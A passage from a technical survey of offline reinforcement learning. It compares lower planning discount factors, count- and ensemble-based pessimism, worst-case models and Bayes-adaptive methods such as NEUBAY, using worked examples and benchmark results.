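with α′ = αγ_plan/γ_eval. Apart from rescaled rewards and a smaller learning rate, the only difference from ordinary learning with γ_eval is the last term, which pulls V(s) towards zero. It comes from a penalty on V(s)² of strength (γ_eval − γ_plan)/(2γ_plan). Twice that strength is the same ratio that gives the number of imaginary observations per real one in the model-based case, or 0.1 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9.

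The penalty applies once for every recorded visit to a state, so frequently visited states contribute more to the total penalty, and states missing from the data get no regularisation. Because the term that fits the data also grows with the number of visits, the penalty has the same strength relative to that term at every visited state, much like the uniform 9% shrinkage of transition probabilities.

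One experiment tested the hypothesis that a lower discount factor helps less when data are uneven, using 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids. The data sets each contained 400 transitions and were drawn from distributions at different distances from uniform. The task was to estimate the values of a fixed random policy. Lowering the discount factor reduced the error most when the data were close to uniform.

This agrees with the theory but doesn't prove the mechanism, because the benefit of standard L₂ regularisation also shrank with uneven data. In a table of values, L₂ regularisation penalises every state equally, however often it appears in the data, so the link between penalty and visits can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps neither penalty can make up for states that the data barely cover. The experiment also measured errors in values, which don't always lead to worse decisions.

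When the agent had to improve its policy over five rounds of data collection, the two kinds of regularisation produced similar gains, and combining them could improve results considerably. On simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience, a lower discount factor often helped, and the best value was generally lower with less data. L₂ regularisation did better on some robot tasks and worse on others. The paper recommends searching for the best discount factor for each task and amount of data.

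### Why the pair-specific method failed without a model

Rathnam and colleagues also tried to tailor regularisation to each state-action pair without a transition model. They used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly estimates the value Q(s, a) of each pair from the recorded rewards and the current estimate of the next state's value. The regularised version mixes the next state's value with the average value over all states, using the weight for each pair that minimises the squared error in Q.

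The researchers calculated this weight in two ways, one giving equal importance to every recorded transition and the other to every pair. The two performed similarly, and both did worse than the model-based method and even a single global weight. Part of the problem is that the calculation needs the true values, but the algorithm uses its current estimates instead. With the true values, the method did better than no regularisation on the Random Chain and GridWorld, but still worse than the model-based methods.

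The larger problem is that the method minimises the error in each estimate, but the agent's choice depends on their order. Suppose three actions in a state lead to futures with true values of 9, 7 and 2, and the agent estimates them at 14, 12 and 4. All the estimates are too high, but their order is right, so with equal immediate rewards the agent would choose correctly. The average estimate is 10. Pulling 14 and 12 towards 10 brings them closer to their true values, so both get a weight of 1 and become 10. Pulling 4 towards 10 would increase its error, so it gets a weight of 0 and stays at 4. Each error is now as small as this method can make it, but the agent can no longer tell the two best actions apart.

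An error shared by all the action values doesn't affect which action is chosen, because the choice depends only on the differences between them. The method still uses its regularisation to remove this shared error, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. Transition probabilities have less of this problem because the estimates and the true probabilities both add up to 1, so the estimates can't all be too high.

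More data did not make the method useful. When the researchers increased the River Swim data from 2 to 17 trajectories of 20 steps, the model-free methods gradually caught up with the model-based ones. But by the time the model-free methods performed well, there was enough data to plan without regularisation.

Rathnam and colleagues got better results by combining ε* with Q-learning, which updates its values after every step in the environment. In their version, each update has probability ε* of using a next state drawn at random instead of the one that actually followed. They calculated ε* from observed frequencies, using the transition formula. In 2023, they reported higher rewards than standard Q-learning on River Swim and Loop, but not on the Random Chain. This fits the explanation that the other method's main fault was minimising the error in Q. The random updates may also have helped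 by spreading the value of distant rewards to states from which the agent had not yet found a way to reach them.

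## Pessimism: penalties and worst-case models

A planner with a fixed data set can't find out whether a rarely tried action is as good as it looks. Pessimistic methods therefore lower the estimated value of such an action, so the planner chooses it only if it looks much better than well-tested alternatives. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains, this reverses the usual strategy of online learning, where an agent raises the values of uncertain actions so that it tries them and learns from the result.

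A planner can be pessimistic by subtracting a penalty from each action's value, or by evaluating each policy under the worst model that fits the data.

### Subtracting a penalty

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed pessimistic value iteration for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backward. At each step, it does the following:

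1. Estimate each action's value from the data, as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a).
3. Raise any negative result to zero, and lower any result that exceeds the largest reward still obtainable.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalised value, and use that value when evaluating the step before.

For a discounted task, the first two operations amount to

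Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s, a, s′) V(s′) − Γ(s, a)

With high probability, the penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the estimate for all state-action pairs at once. The penalised values then never overstate the policy's expected return. When states and actions are few, the penalty is roughly β/√n, where n is the number of times the pair has been observed and β is a multiplier.

Such a penalty corrects the mistake about the machine, which shortening the horizon could not do. Based on the log of ten hard steps with one breakdown, running hard seemed to be worth 5.26 and running gently 5. A penalty of more than 0.05 per hard step reverses that order. The estimated breakdown probability is 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.095. Since a breakdown destroys future rewards worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, one standard error corresponds to a penalty of 0.43 per hard step. This penalty reduces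 the value of running hard to 3.0, so the planner runs the machine gently.

### The ten risky actions again

Suppose the eleventh risky action in the earlier example has a true success probability of 0.9 and has succeeded in 90 of 100 tries. It is worth 0.891, compared with 0.6 for the safe action and 0.495 for each of the ten actions tried only four times.

A penalty of 1/√n subtracts 0.5 from the value of an action with four tries and 0.1 from that of one with 100. Even an action that succeeded on all four tries then has a value of only 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, less than that of the safe action. The eleventh action has a value of 0.891 − 0.1 = 0.791, so the planner chooses it.

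| Planner | Choice if a little-tried action has a perfect record (48% of data sets) | Choice otherwise | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99, no penalty | little-tried action | eleventh action | 0.70 |
| Discount factor 0.5, no penalty | safe action | safe action | 0.60 |
| Discount factor 0.99, penalty 1/√n | eleventh action | eleventh action | 0.89 |

A planning discount factor of 0.5 avoids the bad risky actions but also rules out the good one. The penalty separates the good action from the bad ones because it depends on how much data there is for each action.

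A planner can choose a policy because lucky records in the data inflate its estimated value. Jin and colleagues call this problem a spurious correlation, because the chosen policy and the errors in its estimated value depend on the same data.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Instead of adjusting values, the planner can consider every transition model that is reasonably consistent with the data and choose the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest:

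maximise over policies π: [ minimum over plausible models M of V_M(π) ]

This is a robust Markov decision process. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes many offline methods as versions of it that differ in which models they treat as plausible and how strictly they apply the worst case. It describes subtracting a penalty from the reward as a softer version of the same idea.

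Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, treat a model as plausible if it is close enough to the maximum-likelihood estimate. For each recorded state-action pair, they take the total variation distance between the next-state distributions of the model and the estimate, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of next states. They square this distance, average it over the data and keep every model whose average is below a fixed limit.

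The average is taken over the recorded data, so a model can differ most from the estimate where observations are few. Suppose a longer log contains 990 gentle steps with no breakdown and 10 hard steps with one, and the limit is 0.0001. A plausible model can then raise the breakdown probability of hard running from 0.1 to 0.2, because hard steps make up only 1% of the data. It can raise the probability for gentle running only from 0 to 0.01. In the worst case, always running hard is worth 3.57 and always running gently 4.59, so the planner prefers the gentle policy. For a pair missing from the data, the limit allows any transition probabilities.

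This flexibility makes planning harder. A limit on the average links the state-action pairs, so the planner can't find the worst model one state at a time. If each pair had its own range of plausible probabilities, the planner could take the worst distribution within each Bellman update.

### Why only a good policy needs coverage

Both kinds of pessimism give a policy a cautious value that, with high probability, is no higher than its true value. Write C(π) for this cautious value, π̂ for the policy that maximises it, and π for any other policy. Then

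V(π) − V(π̂) = [ V(π) − C(π) ] + [ C(π) − C(π̂) ] + [ C(π̂) − V(π̂) ]

The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ has the highest cautious value. The last bracket is zero or negative because cautious values do not exceed true ones. The loss relative to π is therefore at most V(π) − C(π), the amount by which the planner undervalues π.

Arumugam and colleagues derived their bound for restricted policy classes from the same three-part split, but in their case the last bracket could be positive because the planner could overvalue the policy it chose. Pessimism removes that source of loss, the one that causes planner overfitting. Only the error in valuing a good policy remains, and it doesn't depend on the amount of data about states that the good policy never visits.

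For pessimistic value iteration, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the expected total penalty under the optimal policy. The factor of two is needed because an estimate can already be too low by the full penalty before the algorithm subtracts the penalty. If the optimal route has ten steps with 100 observations each, and a penalty of 1/√n is large enough to cover the errors, the loss is at most 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2. This bound is the same whether the data contain thousands of observations of the other actions or just one.

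Uehara and Sun's bound for worst-case planning is

loss relative to π ≤ ( c / (1 − γ)² ) × √( K ln(c′m/δ) / n )

for rewards between 0 and 1, where n is now the total number of transitions, m is the number of candidate models, and c and c′ are constants. K measures coverage. It is at most the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If a good policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, K can be as high as 10, and the same guarantee may need ten times as much data. If the pair is missing altogether, this ratio is infinite and may leave no guarantee.

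The bound holds for every policy π, including policies that depend on the whole history. If a hospital's records often include the second-best treatment but never the best one, the planner should therefore do about as well as the second-best. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the candidate models, which is hard to verify when the models are neural networks.

Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better on the hardest problems. Their upper and lower bounds still differ by factors that depend on the size of the problem and the number of steps.

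### Scaling the penalty

In the example with eleven risky actions, the planner chooses correctly for any β between about 0.25 and 2.9. Below that range, it still picks an action with a lucky record of four successes. Above that range, it rejects even the action with 100 tries and takes the safe one.

Theory tends to suggest penalties that are too large. Jin and colleagues' general formula contains an unspecified constant. Suppose this constant is 1, the confidence level is 95%, and the data are 10,000 recorded trajectories from a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 100 steps. The penalty then exceeds the highest possible return until a state-action pair has about 8,200 observations at the same step, while the average pair would have 500. The formula would therefore give almost every action a value of zero.

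A penalty can be smaller if it uses the variance of the outcomes instead of their full possible range. For hard running in the ten-step log, the variance-based penalty is the 0.43 calculated above. Values in that task can range from 0 to 10, so a range-based penalty of the same form would be 0.9 × 10/√10, or 2.85. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls range-based penalties overly pessimistic and recommends variance-based ones. However, the variance estimate is unreliable when there is very little data. A pair observed only once has an estimated variance of zero, so the penalty also needs a term that depends only on the count.

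Rathnam and colleagues point out that the performance of pessimistic value iteration depends on a tight error bound, which may be difficult to find in practice. Their own pair-specific weights don't require such a bound, but they lack a comparable guarantee.

### MOPO and MOReL

Neural-network models have no counts from which to calculate a penalty. Two algorithms from 2020 instead used an ensemble, several networks trained on the same data, to estimate where the model was unreliable.

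MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, trains a policy on simulated steps and replaces each predicted reward with

predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, instead sets a threshold on how much the networks' predictions for a state and action may differ. If they differ by more, the simulation moves to a very low-reward state that the agent can never leave. A MOPO policy may cross an uncertain region if the predicted reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty, but a MOReL policy learns to avoid it. Both methods depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

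Later methods usually combined penalties with short rollouts to limit how much model error accumulates. Ni and colleagues question whether either is necessary. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty and simulates 64 to 512 steps at a time. Like MOReL, it stops a simulation when the ensemble's predictions differ too much, but it then adds the estimated future return instead of applying a penalty.

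Long rollouts help because they depend less on the value estimated at the end of the rollout, which tends to be too high when nothing penalises unfamiliar actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. Versions of NEUBAY with short rollouts failed because they greatly overestimated values.

Across 33 data sets from D4RL and NeoRL, the standard offline learning benchmarks, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic algorithms and set new records on seven. Penalties are therefore not essential for good results with learned models, but removing them did not improve results on every data set. NEUBAY did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage.

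### A lower discount factor as worst-case planning

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a lower planning discount factor can regularise an algorithm that is already pessimistic, or serve as a form of pessimism itself.

For the regularising effect, they combine pessimistic value iteration with a lower discount factor and prove, with high probability, that

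planning loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ_plan) R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ_plan)) + (2c R_max / (1 − γ_plan)²) × √( K d³ ζ / N )

Here N is the total number of transitions, K measures how well they cover the optimal policy, c is a constant and ζ is a logarithm. For a problem small enough to store in a table, d is the number of state-action pairs. The left-hand part is the horizon term from Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues. The right-hand part requires the data to cover a good policy, where their theorem requires n samples of every state-action pair. A small or poorly matched data set makes the right-hand part larger, so the planning discount factor that minimizes the bound is lower.

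The bound suggests which way to adjust the setting, but it is too loose to determine its value. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ_plan = 0.9, γ_eval = 0.99 and c = 1, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 90 million transitions, even with perfect coverage.

For the second effect, Hu and colleagues consider all models of the form

(1 − ε) T̂(s, a, s′) + ε w(s′)

where w can be any distribution over next states but is the same for every state-action pair. The worst choice of w always leads to the state with the lowest value. Hu and colleagues prove that planning for this worst case gives the same optimal policy as using T̂ with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ, which is a special case of the equivalence theorem of Rathnam and colleagues. They conclude that learning with a lower discount factor is equivalent to a kind of model-based pessimism.

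The mathematics is correct, but the interpretation is misleading. A shared w adds the same constant to the value of every action, so it can't make the planner avoid actions with little data. The policy would also be the same if w always led to the best state instead of the worst, so a lower discount factor is equivalent to best-case planning as much as to worst-case planning.

In the longer machine log, planning with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 corresponds to ε = 1/9, with w always leading to a breakdown. The breakdown probability of hard running rises from 0.1 to 0.2, as in Uehara and Sun's worst case, but that of gentle running rises from 0 to 0.11 rather than 0.01, although the log contains 99 times as many gentle steps. Running gently is then worth 2.5 and running hard 3.57, so the planner still wrongly chooses hard running. Using a separate worst-case w for each pair would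 not help, since every w would still lead to a breakdown. Instead, ε would have to be larger for pairs with less data.

Hu and colleagues do prove a guarantee without a horizon term, of the order of

( R_max / (1 − γ_eval)² ) × √( K d² ζ / N )

with slightly different definitions of K and ζ. However, the algorithm in the proof lets ε vary between state-action pairs and limits only its average over the data. It can therefore reduce the discount factor sharply for rarely observed pairs, which is real pessimism. They describe the difference from an ordinary lower discount factor as technical, but it is essential to the result. An ordinary lower discount factor still can't change which of the eleven risky actions looks best, however much data there is on the good one.

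If every state-action pair has the same number of observations, n, a penalty of β/√n subtracts the same amount from every action at every step. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change the policy unless cutting off negative values hides the differences between actions. A lower discount factor can still help, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments with equal samples. Count-based penalties and lower discount factors therefore address different parts of the problem, and using both can make sense.

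### Experiments with noisy and limited data

Hu and colleagues first tested lower discount factors on random problems with 900 states, 10 actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.95. They hid half of the state-action pairs and restricted the agent to actions that seemed to occur in the data. To imitate an imperfect model of the recorded behaviour, they also allowed some pairs that were not in the data. The number of these wrongly allowed pairs was between 4% and 12% of the number in the data. Averaged over 100 problems, a lower discount factor reduced the largest error in the estimated values, and the best discount factor fell as the share of wrongly allowed pairs rose.

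In a second test without that restriction, they hid 50% to 90% of the pairs. A lower discount factor helped more when coverage was poorer. But both tests measured errors in values rather than the quality of the resulting policies. A lower discount factor reduces all estimates, so it can cancel an overestimate without improving the choice between actions.

The tests on D4RL measured actual performance, on a scale where scores run roughly from 0 to 100. Each data set contained 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy, plus up to 100 noisy ones taken from random behaviour. Hu and colleagues compared three algorithms:

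- BCQ, which restricts the agent to actions that resemble the recorded ones;
- TD3+BC, which penalises differences from the recorded actions;
- COMBO, which also trains on steps simulated in a learned model and lowers the values of unfamiliar actions.

The table shows the scores with the usual discount factor of 0.99, followed by those with a lower one, mostly 0.95.

| Task and number of noisy trajectories | BCQ | TD3+BC | COMBO |
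|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 0 | 59.6 → 51.5 | 62.0 → 52.2 | 26.1 → 65.5 |
| Walker2d, 100 | 18.6 → 52.1 | 2.1 → 46.6 | 13.3 → 70.7 |
| Hopper, 0 | 52.8 → 40.3 | 52.5 → 51.0 | 1.5 → 53.5 |
| Hopper, 100 | 1.0 → 41.6 | 1.5 → 46.3 | 1.3 → 52.3 |
| HalfCheetah, 0 | 40.2 → 42.1 | 45.3 → 46.9 | 32.6 → 27.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 100 | 35.4 → 36.4 | 47.3 → 46.1 | 30.0 → 29.3 |

Without noisy trajectories, the lower discount factor improved the score in four of nine cases. With 100 noisy trajectories, it improved the score in seven of nine, with very large gains on Walker2d and Hopper. COMBO's results are the most relevant to planner overfitting because it is the only one of the three algorithms that uses a learned transition model. The lower discount factor greatly improved COMBO's scores on Walker2d and Hopper even without noisy data, but slightly reduced its score on HalfCheetah at every noise level.

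The bound doesn't explain why noisy data did so much harm. Adding 100 random trajectories leaves the 50 useful ones in place. If the addition triples N, it can at most triple K, so the ratio K/N does not rise and the bound stays almost the same. Yet TD3+BC fell from 62.0 to 2.1 on Walker2d. This may be partly because the algorithm keeps its policy close to all recorded actions, including the random ones.

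As expected, the best discount factor for TD3+BC rose as the number of better trajectories increased from 0 to 1,000, alongside 100 noisy ones. Hu and colleagues recommend higher discount factors for large data sets such as the standard D4RL ones. They also found that stronger regularisation of another kind raised the best discount factor, and that tuning both worked better on HalfCheetah than tuning only one.

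A higher discount factor did not always give better results in tasks with sparse rewards. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a distant goal, the algorithm EVL scored 45.7 in the large maze with a discount factor of 0.98 and 37.8 with 0.99. In the smallest maze, it scored 86.7 with 0.98 and 87.4 with 0.99. A discount factor of 0.98 still gives a horizon of 50 steps, so these results do not test a very short horizon.

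To isolate the pessimistic effect, Hu and colleagues used SAC-N, which trains an ensemble of value functions and has no other adjustment for offline data. The scores on HalfCheetah varied with the quality of the recorded policy:

| Recorded data | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Recorded while a policy was improving | 0.6 | 28.1 |
| Moderately good policy | 48.7 | 65.1 |
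| Moderately good and expert policies | 26.7 | 51.4 |
| Expert policy | 80.2 | 82.7 |

On expert recordings of a simulated robot hand, a lower discount factor raised the score from 3.6 to 97.1 for spinning a pen and from 2.2 to 106.4 for opening a door. On a ball-moving task, the score was almost zero with either discount factor.

These gains are too large to dismiss, although each result averages only three training runs, but they don't show that the discount factor acts as pessimism. SAC-N is already pessimistic because it normally uses the lowest estimate in its ensemble, which had 50 value functions in the robot-hand experiments. It also learns values without a transition model, and a lower discount factor can stabilise such learning by reducing the influence of errors in later values. Hu and colleagues call the mechanism "coarse" because a single number affects all state-action pairs,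 and they report that it does not match the best offline algorithms.

### Good actions that pessimism rejects

The main objection to pessimism is that it can reject excellent actions because the data contain few examples of them. In the ten-action example, suppose one of the actions tried only four times had a true success probability of 0.9. With a penalty of 1/√n, the planner would always reject it and lose 0.291, just as with a planning discount factor of 0.5. More data can correct the penalised planner, but not the discounted one. The penalised planner accepts the action after seven tries if all succeed, or after about 12 if the success rate is close to 0.9.

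If the penalty is large enough, the agent never chooses an action that is missing from the data. Ni and colleagues show this with two slot-machine arms. The data contain many pulls of one arm, which pays out half the time, and no pulls of the other. Their ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times as large for the untried arm, so with a large penalty the agent always chose the familiar one, even when the other was much better. An agent without the penalty tried both arms once deployed and then kept to the better one. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when the untried arm was worse, and clearly more when that arm was better.

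This comparison gives the unpenalised agent up to 100 pulls to learn from its mistakes. If 100 pulls remain and ten are enough to judge the new arm, the agent loses about 3 successes by trying it if the arm's true probability is 0.2, and gains about 30 if it is 0.8. With only one pull left, the agent can't use anything it learns from the new arm. A doctor choosing an irreversible treatment is closer to the one-pull case, and a bad outcome there may also matter more than an equally large improvement. The case for pessimism is therefore strongest when the agent can't adapt after training and the data already include a good policy.

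Ni and colleagues prove that the disadvantage of pessimism can be large on badly skewed data. Their benchmark results are consistent with this, as NEUBAY does best on low-quality data sets. When the recorded behaviour is poor, a policy that stays close to what the data cover is unlikely to be good. Small data sets are also a problem because an ensemble's uncertainty estimates depend on the same few observations that make the model unreliable.

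## Planning that tracks the model's uncertainty

Besides using an ensemble of models to compute a penalty, a planner can score each plan on every model, stop a simulation where the models disagree, or look for a policy that adapts as new experience favours one model over another.

### Averaging a plan's value over several models

The simplest of these methods gives each policy π its average value over K models:

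score(π) = (1/K) Σ V(π; M_k), with the sum over the models M₁ to M_K

PETS, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in 2018, popularised this kind of planning with neural networks. It trains several networks on resampled versions of the same data. For each candidate sequence of actions, it simulates many trajectories with different networks and averages their returns. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

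Averaging the models' estimates reduces only the errors that differ between models. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and each model's estimate of a plan's value contains an error shared by all the models, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and an independent error of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.3. By Smith and Winkler's figure for ten options, the estimated value of the best-looking plan is too high by an average of 0.60 with one model and 0.44 with five. Even with infinitely many models it would be 0.39 too high, because the shared error remains.

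The models share errors because they learn from the same observations. In the example with ten risky actions, suppose one action succeeded in all four tries. Every resampled data set that includes this action contains only successes for it. All the models give it a success probability of 1, so their average is also 1 and they don't disagree. A penalty based on disagreement would miss this mistake too, but a penalty based on counts would catch it.

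Sampling models from a Bayesian posterior does better. If the prior is right and the planner averages over the whole posterior, the chosen policy's estimated value is correct on average, just as the posterior mean is in a single decision, which in principle removes the optimizer's curse. But an ensemble of networks only approximates a posterior, and a planner that compares many plans on five sampled models can still choose one that happens to do well on those five.

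How long each simulation keeps the same model also matters. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* draws a new model at every simulated step. In the door example, this repeats the mistake of planning on the posterior mean, because a door that is locked at one step can be unlocked at the next. Keeping one model for the whole simulation avoids this. The method also weights its models by how well they match the agent's current value estimates, rather than by how well they fit the data. A model could therefore gain weight by matching values that are too high, although the method limits how far the policy can move at each update.

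*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) merges the ensemble's predictions into one normal distribution with the same mean and variance, then calculates the expected value of the next state exactly instead of sampling. This removes sampling noise, which can make the worse of two actions look better. When Sharma and Precup added noise to the observations, their method stayed stable, while planners that used samples or only the mean prediction did worse.

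However, merging the predictions of different models can produce a distribution centred on an outcome that none of them predicts. If one model predicts that a robot will end up at position 1 and another predicts position 3, each with a variance of 0.25, the merged distribution has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.25. If there are obstacles at 1 and 3, both models predict a crash, but the merged prediction is centred on the gap between them.

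*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) reports an ablation in which its planner, GTP, averaged a return of 5,546 on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, with an ensemble of models and only 1,998 with a single model. Better exploration may account for part of the difference, because GTP also explores by trying plans that look good on at least one model in the ensemble. When learning values, GTP takes the median over the models, and without that precaution the return fell to 3,567.

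### Ending a simulation where the model is unreliable

A learned model can be accurate in one part of an environment and useless in another, so using a single rollout length everywhere is a compromise. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the length depend on the state. Their agent estimates a state's value by simulating h steps and adding the discounted rewards to the discounted value it currently assigns to the last state. They prove that the model's errors change this estimate by at most a constant times the discounted sum of the model's one-step prediction errors along the rollout.

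The agent can learn that sum in the same way as it learns values, with prediction error in place of reward:

C(s, a, h) = W(s, a) + γ × expected value of C(s′, a′, h − 1)

W(s, a) is the distance between the real and the predicted next state, and C is zero for h = 0. The agent then averages the estimates for all lengths h from 0 to a maximum, weighting each in proportion to exp(−C/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly errors reduce the weight.

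The paper's experiments use a maximum of five steps and τ = 0.01. With these settings, a perfect model gives all six lengths (zero to five steps) equal weight, for an average of 2.5 steps. If discounting is ignored, a prediction error of 0.001 per step reduces the average to 2.2 steps, and an error of 0.01 per step reduces it to 0.6.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms, with a model that was exact in three of them and predicted random positions in the fourth. The agent learned to use almost no simulation in the fourth room and longer simulations elsewhere. It learned faster than an agent without a model, while an agent that always simulated five steps failed to learn. The method also worked in mazes with a model that had been trained in an open space and was right about movement but wrong about walls.

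The benefit disappeared when the agent had to learn its model during the task. Xiao and colleagues think the model changed too quickly for the error estimates to stay accurate. Training the model only on the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors restored the benefit. Scarce data adds another difficulty, because a network can memorise a few transitions and predict them perfectly, so its error on them may be far smaller than on new ones.

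Ensemble disagreement is the more common signal in newer methods. GTP gives more weight to lengths at which its models predict similar returns. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) ends a simulation once uncertainty passes a threshold, but never before the fourth step. It sets the threshold to the uncertainty observed at a chosen step near the end of a warm-up period. It applies the rule while training the model itself, so that very uncertain predictions don't affect the training.

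### Policies that learn which model is right

Averaging over models is more useful if the policy can react to what happens. The problem of finding the best such policy is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. It has the same objective, the average value over the posterior, but the policy's actions may depend on everything the agent has seen since it started acting. As *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains, the posterior from the recorded data becomes the prior for this new phase. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the update as

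probability of a model now ∝ its probability given the recorded data × the probability it gave to the new experience

Suppose an agent chooses ten times between a safe action that gives a reward of 0.6 and a risky one that gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent has two equally likely models, one in which the risky action succeeds 20% of the time and one in which it succeeds 90% of the time. The average chance of success is 0.55, so a planner that must commit to one action for all ten rounds chooses the safe one, for a total reward of 6.

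An adaptive planner tries the risky action once. If the action succeeds, the probability of the better model rises to 82% and the chance of another success to 77%, so the agent continues. If it fails, the chance of success drops to 28%, and the agent switches to the safe action. This plan earns 6.8 on average. The first try earns 0.05 less on average than the safe action, but what the agent learns from it adds about 0.095 to the average reward in each later round. Trying the risky action is therefore worthwhile only if there are at least two rounds.

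An exact solution is rarely possible, because the planner has to treat the probabilities of all the models as part of the state. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that existing methods therefore approximate the posterior over transition models directly, usually with an ensemble. The agent can then train a policy with memory on simulations from different models, and the policy can learn to identify which model it is in from recent events, without calculating any probabilities.

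### NEUBAY's long simulations

NEUBAY, the algorithm of Ni and colleagues that uses no uncertainty penalty, follows this approach. It trains 100 networks on the recorded data and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random point in a recorded trajectory and give the policy the history up to that point.
2. Pick one network at random and simulate the policy with it, keeping the same network throughout.
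3. Stop when the task ends, the time limit arrives or the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.
4. Train the policy and its value estimates on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps.

The uncertainty of a state-action pair is the standard deviation of the 100 networks' average predictions for it. Ni and colleagues set the threshold at a quantile of the recorded pairs' uncertainties. With a quantile of 0.9, the simulation stops when uncertainty exceeds that of 90% of the recorded pairs. If simulated steps resembled recorded ones and each had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, a simulation would last about ten steps. With the default quantile of 1.0, the simulation stops only when uncertainty exceeds that of every recorded pair.

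With the default, a quarter of simulations typically lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the data set, and the longest lasted 256 to 1,000. Lower thresholds shortened the simulations and reduced the scores:

| Quantile | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit robot hand | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
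| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

The last two columns leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero. At a quantile of 0.9, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 data sets.

Long simulations need a model whose errors don't grow too quickly. Ni and colleagues use layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed size at every step. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting state grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Without it, the predicted states in their illustration diverged after about ten steps. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to 5 lowered the average D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to 65.9.

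### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

The next table gives NEUBAY's score on each D4RL locomotion data set and the best score among the 15 other methods compared, nearly all of which are pessimistic.

| Recorded data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 37.0 / 45.4 | 24.5 / 33.4 | 34.1 / 27.9 |
| Recorded while a policy was improving | 72.1 / 77.6 | 110.6 / 109.9 | 99.3 / 98.7 |
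| Moderately good policy | 78.6 / 84.3 | 54.2 / 110.8 | 106.4 / 95.5 |
| Moderately good and expert policies | 109.5 / 110.0 | 114.8 / 113.2 | 120.7 / 122.8 |

This comparison puts NEUBAY at a disadvantage, since the best of 15 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Averages over whole benchmarks are fairer, but NEUBAY trails there too. It scored 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, against 83.6 for the best single method, and 64.7 on NeoRL locomotion, against 73.3. On Adroit, it scored 21.1, against 28.1 for the best model-based method. The largest gap was on AntMaze, where NEUBAY scored 28.8 against 64.9.

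Ni and colleagues sorted the 33 data sets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality data sets and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. They suggest that the ensemble may represent the posterior poorly when coverage is narrow.

Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY nearly doubled its score on Hopper with moderately good data, from 54.2 to 105.8. It also helped on a few other data sets, but each needed a different penalty strength. A small penalty made little difference to the average locomotion score, and a large one reduced it. On AntMaze, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

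Memory helped less than one would expect from the Bayesian argument. A version of the policy that saw only the current state scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, compared with 80.1 for the full version, and scored slightly higher than the full version on NeoRL, 66.8 to 64.7. Memory was essential only on AntMaze, where the policy scored 1.3 without it. Most of NEUBAY's performance on the locomotion tasks must therefore come from something other than adapting to new experience, most likely its long simulations.

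The scores also depend on information that a real offline agent would not have. For each data set, the researchers chose the learning rate and the share of recorded data in training by testing policies in the true environment. This is common practice on these benchmarks, but a hospital could not do it. When value estimates grow too high, Ni and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate or the discount factor, the latter being the oldest remedy for planner overfitting.

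### Failure with a perfect model

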